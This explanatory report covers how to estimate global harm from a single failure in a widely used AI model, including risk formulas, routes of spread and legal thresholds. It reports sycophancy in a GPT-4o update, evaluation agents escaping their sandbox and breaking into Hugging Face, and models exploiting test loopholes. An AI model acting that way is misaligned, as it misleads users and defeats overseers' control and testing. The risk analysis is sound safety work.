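# Estimating the Global Harm from a Single Failure in a Widely Deployed AI System

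## What a global-scale AI failure is and what an estimate of it contains

Estimating the global harm from an AI failure means working out, before anything has gone wrong, how much harm would follow worldwide if a particular model failed. An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, and one model can serve people in most countries and run inside thousands of organisations. Insurers want an estimate because they may have to pay for the harm, regulators because many firms rely on the same few suppliers, and developers because they decide whether to release the model, but few of them have one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little or no human oversight) mostly falls under existing cyber and liability policies, where nobody has priced it.

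### Where the boundaries lie

The worst outcomes an estimator has to consider would be global catastrophes. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), uses its title for risks that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. The editors say that the term has no sharp definition. They count an influenza pandemic that kills millions as a global catastrophe but not a major earthquake, and they deliberately don't specify where between the two the threshold lies.

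Bostrom and Cirkovic grade a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects them) and its probability. A failure can be global in scope without being catastrophic. If a popular assistant began to add a minute to every cooking time, the error would reach every continent and hardly anyone would notice. Their own example is a warming of the planet by a thousandth of a degree. An estimate of a global failure should therefore allow for both minor and catastrophic harm.

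A single failure with wide reach also differs from many unrelated small ones, even when the average number of failures is the same. Suppose a thousand firms each run an AI assistant, and each assistant has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are unrelated, about ten firms suffer one each year. Seven or thirteen would be ordinary, but thirty would be extremely rare. Now suppose that all thousand assistants run on one model and can fail only through a fault in that model. All thousand then fail together about one year in a hundred, and none fail in the other years. The average is still ten firms a year. Nagaraj (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calls such a fault a common shock and argues that no single institution's risk management can deal with it. The damage may also exceed the sum of the individual losses. Hacker, Edwards and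 Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe a leading language model whose biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation all at once, until whole institutions stop doing their job properly.

Slow social change is a different subject because it has no single moment of failure from which to count harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they discuss the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks. (Hacker and colleagues also use "systemic" for the sudden failure of a single model.) Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a step-by-step method for quantifying AI risk, but they do not claim that it works for labour-market disruption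 or other diffuse risks that build up over time.

Malicious use is harder to exclude, because when an attacker exploits a weakness in a model, everyone who relies on that model shares the weakness. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on the regulation of British firms, lists an exploited vulnerability alongside biased output and loss of service as failures that would affect every dependent firm at once.

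The most severe outcome is human extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks, which threaten to end intelligent life from Earth or to ruin its prospects permanently, as a subset of global catastrophic risks. Nobody recovers from such an event or learns from it, and how much worse it would be than a catastrophe people survive depends on disputed questions about the value of future lives. If an estimator includes extinction in the same sum as other harms, it will dominate the total, because even a tiny probability is multiplied by an almost limitless loss. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed published scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system and sorted them into three categories by severity and by how hard it would be to stop the harm. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people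 can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers extinction. They warn that the boundaries are inexact. Still, a failure whose harm someone can add up afterwards belongs under deviation or bounded loss of control.

### The basic terms

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, introduced the term *foundation model* for a model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The same model may answer an airline's customers, summarise a doctor's notes and help a pupil with fractions, under three brand names. Bommasani and colleagues warn that adapted models inherit the foundation model's flaws, so a single flaw can appear in all three products.

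*Deployment* means the model in actual use, with the products, tools and permissions around it. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish it from research because a model directly affects people only once it is in use. They also note that a specific system with specific users is easier to reason about than a foundation model in general, which is a good reason to begin an estimate with the deployment. Stix and colleagues describe a deployment by its context (what the system is for and where it runs), its affordances (the means it has of affecting the world) and its permissions (what it may do with those means). For example, two offices might use assistants that run on the same model. In one, the assistant drafts payment orders and a clerk signs them; in the other, the assistant sends the money itself. If the assistant misplaces a decimal point, the clerk in the first office corrects it, but the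 second office may lose a month's payroll.

*Exposure* is the set of people, organisations and tasks that a given failure would reach. It depends on the failure as well as the model. If a model confuses the names of two medicines, but only in Portuguese, the people exposed are those who ask about those medicines in Portuguese, so the model's total number of users is a poor guide to how many people are exposed. People can also be exposed without choosing to use an AI product. Google built a foundation model called BERT into its search engine, and people who typed in queries used it without knowing.

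A *single point of failure* is a component, such as the only bridge to an island, on which many others depend and whose failure stops or corrupts them all. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models account for more than 80% of deployments. But each provider runs several models in several versions, and a fault in one version may not affect the others. A provider's market share is therefore closer to an upper limit on a fault's reach than to an estimate of it.

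*Correlated failure* means that several systems fail together more often than chance would produce. Two alarm clocks plugged into one wall socket will both stay silent if the socket loses power, which makes the socket a single point of failure. But correlation can arise without any shared part. Two pupils who learned from the same faulty textbook will make the same mistake in separate exam rooms. Hacker and colleagues also allow for this case, in which institutions use different models but still fail together because the developers trained those models on similar data or gave them similar designs.

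### The risk equation

Murray and colleagues calculate a risk as the product of three terms:

*harm per year = frequency of the triggering event × probability that the chain of events completes × size of the harm*

The frequency is a rate per year and can be larger than one. The middle term is a probability and cannot.

In an invented example, a developer's update breaks a model's unit conversions once every two years, a frequency of 0.5 a year. Harm follows only if the developer's tests miss the fault (probability 0.2), the companies that use the model also miss it (0.5), and people act on the wrong figures before anyone withdraws the update (0.3). The probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.03. If the resulting harm is $400 million, the *expected loss* is 0.5 × 0.03 × $400 million, or $6 million a year. The expected loss is the average loss, with each possible outcome weighted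 by its probability.

Such calculations most easily go wrong in the middle term. Each probability in the chain must be conditional on the failures before it. If the companies check the model's work with another copy of the same model, they will very likely miss a fault that the developer missed. The 0.5 probability that they miss it then rises towards 1, and the expected loss rises towards $12 million.

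Nagaraj adapts a similar formula from banking, where lenders multiply the probability that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan they would lose and by the amount outstanding. In Nagaraj's version these become the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or exposure. The size of the harm is therefore severity times exposure. The $400 million above might be 2 million people at $200 each, and the estimator can look for the number of people in usage records and the cost per person elsewhere. However, Nagaraj's formula is for a single agent. For a population of agents on one model it is only a starting point, because the agents' failures are no longer separate events.

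Murray and colleagues developed their equation mainly on cyberattacks, where they count the attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each tactic works and the damage per success. An accident has no attackers, so the estimator has to count some other trigger, such as updates or outages. The multiplication is easier to reuse for accidents than the evidence behind the numbers is.

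One chain is also only one scenario. Yacov Haimes, in a chapter of the collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, uses Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Kaplan later added that the set should be complete, or at least contain all the important scenarios. That is difficult for foundation models because, as Bommasani and colleagues stress, they fail in unexpected ways. Omitting a scenario makes the total too low, while overlapping scenarios make it too high, as Haimes points out, because the overlap is counted twice. For example, "wrong unit conversions" and "wrong medical doses" would overlap.

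### What an average leaves out

Two very different risks can have the same expected loss. A risk that costs $1 million every year has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and so does one that costs $1 billion once in a thousand years on average.

Over ten years the steady risk costs $10 million. The rare one most likely costs nothing, because the chance of ten years without a loss is 0.999^10, or about 99%. In the other 1% of cases, the loss is at least $1 billion. A firm with $50 million in reserve can budget for the steady loss, but the rare loss would be at least twenty times its reserve. Past records also give little warning, since thirty years of records on the rare risk would have a 97% chance of showing no loss.

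Haimes raises the same objection using polluted groundwater as an example. A contamination of 2 parts per billion with a probability of 0.1, and one of 20,000 parts per billion with a probability of 0.00001, each add 0.2 to the expected value, though no one in charge of a water supply would treat them alike. He proposes reporting other figures alongside the average. The analyst divides the outcomes into bands, from frequent and mild to rare and severe, and calculates the expected damage within each band. In the worst thousandth of years, the rare risk described earlier has an expected loss of $1 billion, while the steady one still has an expected loss of $1 million. Haimes concedes that the analyst's choice of where to divide the bands is subjective. Murray and colleagues prefer to state the probability that a year's damage will exceed a given sum. This also distinguishes the two risks, because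 only the rare one has any chance of costing more than $500 million this year.

The average is still useful for an insurer with many small, unrelated risks. Good and bad results cancel out, so the average is close to what the company will actually pay. Results do not cancel out in this way when the policies all depend on one model.

### Risk and uncertainty

The thousand-year figure assumed that the odds are known. In the strict sense, *risk* refers to situations where people know the odds, as with a fair die, and *uncertainty* to those where they don't. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that craters and sky surveys allow a fairly good estimate of the probability of an asteroid impact. No rigorous method gives the probability of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon in the next decade, so analysts rely on analogy, plausibility and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic see a continuum between these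 cases and would not exclude the less tractable risks, since some of the largest are among them.

Failures of an AI model fall at different points on that continuum. A developer can count past outages but has far fewer past cases to count of a quiet error that corrupts work in thousands of firms before anybody notices. Murray and colleagues say that data on harm traceable to AI systems are scarce in general. The existing data also age quickly, because both the models and the work they do change from year to year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so insurers' statistical models lag behind the systems they describe.

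If the probability of a failure is unknown, an estimate should not treat it as zero. Bostrom and Cirkovic use the example of a cave that may or may not have a lion in it. A person who cannot tell has reason to stay out. Similarly, a model either contains a certain fault or does not, and until someone finds out which, an estimate should include the possible harm.

Estimators usually handle this uncertainty by giving each term in the equation a range. Suppose that in the invented case the trigger happens between 0.1 and 2 times a year, the chain completes with a probability between 0.003 and 0.1, and the harm is between $50 million and $5 billion. The product then ranges from $15,000 a year, with every term at its lowest, to $1 billion a year, with every term at its highest. Both extremes are unlikely, because all three terms would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Murray and colleagues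 therefore ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each term, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each term and multiplies them to see how often each result comes up. This produces a range of possible losses and their probabilities. These are only as reliable as the experts' estimates, since the simulation adds no information about the odds.

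### The order of the work

An estimator who has to produce such a figure for a deployed model can take the steps in this order:

1. Describe the failure: which fault, in which deployment, and by what route it reaches many people at once.
2. Choose what to count, whether deaths, money or well-being.
3. Work out who is exposed and how many of them the failure would harm, leaving out harm that would have happened anyway.
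4. Judge how likely the failure is, usually from very few past cases.
5. Judge whether many systems would fail together.
6. Estimate the largest losses separately from the average.
7. Decide how far to trust the result, and what to do if the answer is "not far".

In practice, an estimator may have to repeat earlier steps. For example, an estimator who discovers in the fifth step that two supposedly separate systems run on the same model has to return to the third step and recount the people exposed.

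## How one fault can reach many people at once

Describing a failure is the first step of an estimate, and naming the fault is only part of it. The estimator also needs to know how the fault spreads, who will notice it and what will stop it, because the harm builds up for as long as the fault is active. For a fault that does steady damage,

*total harm = people harmed per day × harm per person × days until the fault stops*

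The number of days a fault lasts is the time people take to notice it plus the time they take to repair it. Suppose a fault costs 10,000 people $50 each per day, and the developer needs one day to repair it. The total loss is about $500,000 if somebody notices the fault within an hour, and about $45 million if nobody notices it for three months.

A fault can reach many people at once by at least five routes. Some give the developer a warning within minutes, while others may give none for months.

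### A bad update

Developers keep changing a model after they release it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its model GPT-4o in about a year. Most people use such a model through the developer's servers, so they all get the new version, and any fault in it, without installing anything.

In April 2025 one of these updates made GPT-4o sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

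The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback.

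OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague unease, and released the update.

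The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, and OpenAI took roughly three days to recognise it. Users had little reason to look for a change, because the company had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

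ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, which is an upper limit on exposure. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people acted on bad advice. If one user in 100,000 had done something seriously harmful as a result (an invented rate), that would have been 5,000 people. They would have lived in many countries, and each case would have looked like a private misfortune. For most people the harm from an update like this is slight, and the total harm depends on how many vulnerable people it reaches and what they ask about.

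### An outage

An outage is much easier to notice, because the service stops working. Late on 9 June 2025, a routine update to the operating system on OpenAI's servers restarted a network program, which clashed with another program and cut many of the servers off from the network. OpenAI reported that alerts went off immediately. At the worst point, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did about 25% of requests to the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. Full service returned at 3 p.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after the outage began. Repair took nearly all of that time because the engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers quickly and had to reinstall the servers' system software.

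The worst period ran from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. in California, which was 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London, most of a working day. An estimator who assumes a fault is minor because it happens during the developer's night will underestimate the harm in places where it is daytime.

Rival services can also fail on the same day. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had overlapping outages. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but simultaneous outages of all three are unusual.

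The reach of an outage is hard to measure from outside. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received more than 340,000 about ChatGPT that day, its highest figure for the service in over a year, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Many people whose chatbot fails will never file a complaint, and some who do are mistaken about the cause. In a later incident, described in International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, the fault affected only the tools that business customers use to track their usage, yet more than 80% of the complaints at the time were about ChatGPT.

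For most people, a few hours without a chatbot means delay. For businesses, the effects can include lost revenue, late decisions and broken service agreements, according to Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. The harm is greater where people can no longer do the work without the model. A hospital that uses AI to decide which scans a doctor should read first can go back to the old procedure for an afternoon if the staff remember it. Otherwise, urgent scans will wait in the queue with the others. An outage would probably have to last for days, and reach hospitals or payment systems in many countries, before it did much damage to global well-being.

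Outages also leave better records than the other routes do. One monitoring service counted more than 100 ChatGPT incidents between mid-August and mid-November 2026, though International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?* notes that the count includes minor problems with single features.

### An inherited flaw

A product built on an AI model also depends on whatever the model depends on, such as software libraries, data centres and network equipment. A fault in any of these can affect products whose makers have never dealt with the supplier responsible.

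On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance job went wrong at a company that provides infrastructure to OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reported that the failure disrupted traffic into and out of one region and caused errors for some users of ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic then caused a second disruption, which ended nearly seven hours after the first began. A small firm's customer-service assistant built on the API could have stopped working that day because of the failed maintenance job at OpenAI's supplier.

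The shared component can also be inside the developer's own systems. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that handles logins and other functions, causing errors again in ChatGPT, the API and Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that this was the company's fourth incident in four days and that 900 million people use its platform each week.

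Products such as Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several companies, are at the other end of the chain. When Grok and Claude failed on 3 September, Cursor had problems too, which its maker attributed to the two models.

All of these faults interrupted a service, so people noticed them quickly. A flaw in a model's answers, or malicious code hidden in a shared component, can spread along the same chain without interrupting anything. Suppose a developer publishes a free invoice-reading model that an attacker has altered to overlook one supplier's overcharging. Every accounting product built on the model will miss the overcharging too. The makers of those products test their own features and have no particular reason to test for this. When a customer finally notices, they will complain to one maker, who may take weeks to work out that the cause lies elsewhere, while the other products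 keep approving the invoices.

Repair can also be slow. A developer can replace a model on its own servers, but if product makers have downloaded a faulty component, each of them has to install the correction. Suppose 1,000 products contain the component, and each week makers correct half of the products that still have the flaw. After four weeks, about 60 products would still have it. The harm depends on which products these are, since the same flaw might be trivial in a game and fatal in a hospital.

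### Wrong outputs that nobody notices

A model can also run without interruption, in the version its developer intended, and still give wrong answers that people act on. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the leading ones excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simpler. This unevenness makes their mistakes harder to catch. For example, a doctor who has seen a system correctly diagnose a rare disease may not think to check its arithmetic.

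Even a careful user may have no way to see the error. Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same model to suggest doses, and each clinic normally sees about 50 cases of kidney damage a year. The model suggests slightly too high a dose of one common drug, which adds three cases a year at each clinic. Each clinic's count varies by chance by about seven from year to year, so 53 cases would not worry anyone. Across all 1,000 clinics, the expected total is 50,000 and chance variation is only about 220. The extra 3,000 cases would be clear to anyone who added up the figures from every clinic, but no single clinic has all of those figures.

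A bank's model may underestimate the income of self-employed people and refuse them loans they could have repaid. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so they cannot compare it with the others. The bank does not see the mistake either, because it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Similarly, a model may write code that passes every ordinary test but leaves a security hole, and thousands of programmers may accept the same few lines.

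Those who hold records from many organisations, such as health agencies, financial regulators and insurers, are best placed to notice the fault. They can do so only if the records show which decisions involved the model, and often no one will have recorded that.

Withdrawing the model prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in place. Patients keep taking the wrong dose until someone reviews their prescriptions, and the insecure code stays in products until someone finds it. The formula at the start of this section underestimates the harm from such faults because it covers only the time until the fault stops. In health care especially, a small error that lasts for years could do more damage than a dramatic failure that ends the same day.

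### Agents that act wrongly in large numbers

AI agents act through tools such as a web browser, a company's payment system or a programmer's command line, so their mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. If 50,000 firms use the same agent to pay bills and a fault makes it pay one $300 invoice twice at each firm, the firms may overpay a total of $15 million before any of them opens in the morning.

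The best-documented failure of many agents at once happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

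These agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so the incident is poor evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would do the same, but it is better evidence of how such a failure spreads. The agents exchanged messages, and OpenAI lists their habit of adopting goals from one another among the causes, so one agent's bad idea can become the plan of many others.

OpenAI was also slow to notice the intrusion. Its agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but the security alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came only on 19 July. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)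 reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

How much the agents could harm well-being depends on their permissions, including any they can obtain for themselves. Agents with access to a platform like Hugging Face could in principle introduce a flaw into a popular model there, and everyone who downloaded the altered version would get the flaw too. A severe enough case would be what Stix and colleagues call a bounded loss of control.

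### Single points of failure

Each of these routes runs through a single point of failure, whether that is a model, a login service or a data centre. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. These people are unevenly spread. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A failure of one popular model would therefore be global, but it would affect some countries much more than others.

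They also warn that models have become harder to test reliably before release. Models are now more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. When thousands of products depend on one model, the developer's tests are often the only ones that examine the model itself.

### The case for containment

There is a good argument that people would stop most such failures before the harm became very large. The developer can correct a fault for everyone at once, for the same reason that the fault can reach everyone at once. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day by changing what ran on its servers, whereas a carmaker with a faulty brake has to persuade each owner to visit a garage. A serious fault in a popular model should also be noticed quickly, because so many people encounter it. The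 outages described above ended within a day, the GPT-4o update lasted less than a week, and none of them came close to a global catastrophe.

This record is biased, however, because people can document only the failures they notice, and those are the easiest to stop. A dosing error that nobody has traced to a model would not appear in the record.

Developers and their customers mainly rely on four measures, and none of them works on every route:

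| Route | Staged release | Rollback | Human checks | Rival suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update | Limits it, if the developer measures the behaviour that changed | Stops it | Catch some errors at work, few in private conversations | Help those who notice and switch |
| Outage | Prevents some that begin with an update | Stops some that begin with an update | Do not stop it | Help, if they have spare capacity and separate infrastructure |
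| Inherited flaw | Limits a new flaw, not one already in use | Works on the developer's servers, not on downloaded copies | Catch it only if it shows in the output | Help, if they don't use the same component |
| Unnoticed wrong outputs | Seldom reveals them | Prevents new errors, leaves old ones | Catch what the checker can recognise | Limit the spread, if their models make different mistakes |
| Agents | Limits how many can act | Stops further actions, does not undo past ones | Stop actions that need approval | Do not stop the agents |

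In a *staged release*, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault in GPT-4o. If only 1% of its 500 million weekly users had received the update in that time, at most 5 million people would have been exposed. But a small group of users had already tried that version in the A/B test, and they liked it. A longer test would have produced more approval, because the fault was a tendency to please people. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

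Small trials also miss rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 90% chance of producing no cases. The same update would seriously harm about 5,000 of 500 million users.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version, and it works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. If the fault has been in the model since its first release, the developer must either repair the model or switch it off, which causes an outage. A developer also cannot roll back a model whose files people have downloaded and run on their own computers, and some of those people will never hear about the problem.

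*Human checks* work best when the checker can see that something is wrong and has time to look. A clerk will probably question a payment of $40,000 for printer paper, but few clerks would question one of $412 that should have been $402. If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs a minute to check each one, that person can check only 60 of them. Firms will therefore tend to reserve checks for large or unusual actions, so small errors can repeat across thousands of accounts. Checkers may also come to trust a system that is nearly always right.

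Customers can switch to a rival supplier when one fails, and Dai advised firms to use several models and to plan for working without any. The need for a plan to work without any became clear on 3 September, when SpaceXAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all had failures. SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners", companies that use its machines. Its competitor Anthropic rents computing capacity from it. Anthropic attributed Claude's problems to an infrastructure issue, but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said whether the Memphis outage was involved. OpenAI blamed its own routing error. The large cloud companies reported no trouble that day, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three failures had a common cause. Whatever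 the explanation, a customer who kept Claude as a backup for Grok had no working backup that morning.

When one AI supplier fails, its customers could overload the others by switching to them. Some users suspected that this happened to ChatGPT when people lost access to Claude and Grok, though ITPro reported it only as speculation and OpenAI's routing error may be enough to explain the problem. Suppose three suppliers have equal numbers of customers and each can handle 20% more work than usual. If one fails and its customers divide themselves between the other two, each of those faces 50% more work and may fail as well. Switching suppliers therefore may not work when thousands of firms do it in the same hour, even though it works for one firm alone. If it doesn't work, those firms will need staff who can still do the job without the model.

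## Choosing what to count: deaths, money or well-being

After describing a failure, the estimator has to choose a unit for adding up the harm, and the choice can change which failure looks worst. An outage on a working day may cost businesses a great deal of money without injuring anyone. The dosing error at 1,000 clinics damages patients' kidneys, but treating those patients may cost far less than the outage. The outage is probably the larger failure in dollars, but the dosing error causes a greater loss of years of healthy life.

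### Thresholds in laws and company policies

Lawmakers and developers face the same choice when they decide which harms are serious enough to trigger special duties. California's act applies to frontier models, which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gave New York's RAISE Act the same thresholds and single-incident rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

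*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, text as of May 2026) defines two relevant terms. A *systemic risk* arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them, but the definition has no numerical threshold. An event that causes a single death can count as a *serious incident*.

OpenAI has two thresholds as well. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy on dangerous capabilities, reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the new laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges in the latter that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

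Bostrom and Cirkovic set the highest threshold. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, but not if it causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses.

| Definition | Harm to people | Money | Single incident required? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | One of three kinds of conduct by the model |
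| New York RAISE Act as amended, catastrophic risk | Same | Same, but a fall in the value of shares does not count | Yes | Same |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | No number | No | Specific to the most advanced capabilities; can spread at scale |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious harm to property, no number | Yes | None on size; damage to infrastructure, rights or the environment also counts |
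| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Extra criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, global catastrophe | 10 million deaths qualify, 10,000 do not | $10 trillion qualifies, $10 billion does not | Not stated | Global scale |

These numbers are conventions, and they have changed. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the bar at more than 100 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* referred only to "many individuals". OpenAI's threshold may change again, since the company is rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,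 Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity.

The single-incident rule is hard to apply when a fault causes a few deaths in each of many places. Suppose a dosing error kills three patients at each of 1,000 clinics over a year. One fault has killed 3,000 people, but a developer's lawyer could describe the deaths as 1,000 incidents, each far below the threshold of 50. Neither state's act defines "single incident", so a court might have to decide.

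In this case the question might never arise, because both acts also require the model to have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. A wrong dose fits none of these, and although a careless human doctor might be guilty of manslaughter, that crime is not on the list. The conduct of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 does fit the list, but OpenAI reported no deaths and no loss of anything like $1 billion.

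OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no such list. But the company tracks a capability most closely only if, among other criteria, its harm would be immediate or nobody could feasibly remedy it. A dosing error that builds up over years, and that doctors could correct once they knew of it, would probably not meet that criterion.

The definitions also affect which estimates exist. Under both acts, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. New York forbids materially false statements about such risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither duty extends to ordinary errors, however many people they harm. A developer's assessment of "catastrophic risk" therefore does not necessarily cover everything that could go badly wrong with the model.

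EU reporting rules cover more kinds of harm. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) agree to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, which explicitly includes mental health. It is unclear how severe a mental harm must be to qualify. The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the guidance covers only high-risk AI systems, not the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

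### Deaths

The simplest unit is a death:

*expected deaths = people exposed × increase in each person's chance of dying*

If a fault raises the chance of dying by one in 10,000 for 2 million patients, it can be expected to cause 200 deaths. Most countries register deaths, and counting only deaths avoids having to decide how one kind of harm compares with another.

Such a simple count treats the death of a child and the death of a 95-year-old as equal, and ignores every injury. California and New York add serious injuries to the total, so 51 people who recover from their injuries count the same as 51 people who die. A count of deaths also leaves out any failure that ruins people without killing them.

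### Money

Some losses already have a price, such as repairs, stolen funds, medical treatment and lost output, but the estimator still has to decide which to count. Suppose an outage prevents $3 billion of sales, and customers make $2 billion of those purchases the next day. The lasting loss is at most $1 billion. OpenAI's term "economic damage" would cover that loss, but lost sales may not count as "damage to, or loss of, property", which the two states require. Insurers count only the part their policies cover.

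New York's exclusion of share values also prevents double counting. If a developer's shares lose $50 billion after a fault, part of that fall reflects the compensation claims and lost customers that investors expect. Adding the full $50 billion to the cost of those claims and lost customers would count that part twice.

To include deaths, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death, or accept in wages to take them. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death per year in return for $1,000 more in annual pay. Together they receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one of them dies from the added risk, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US government agencies use figures of roughly this size. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not what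 anyone would pay to save a particular person.

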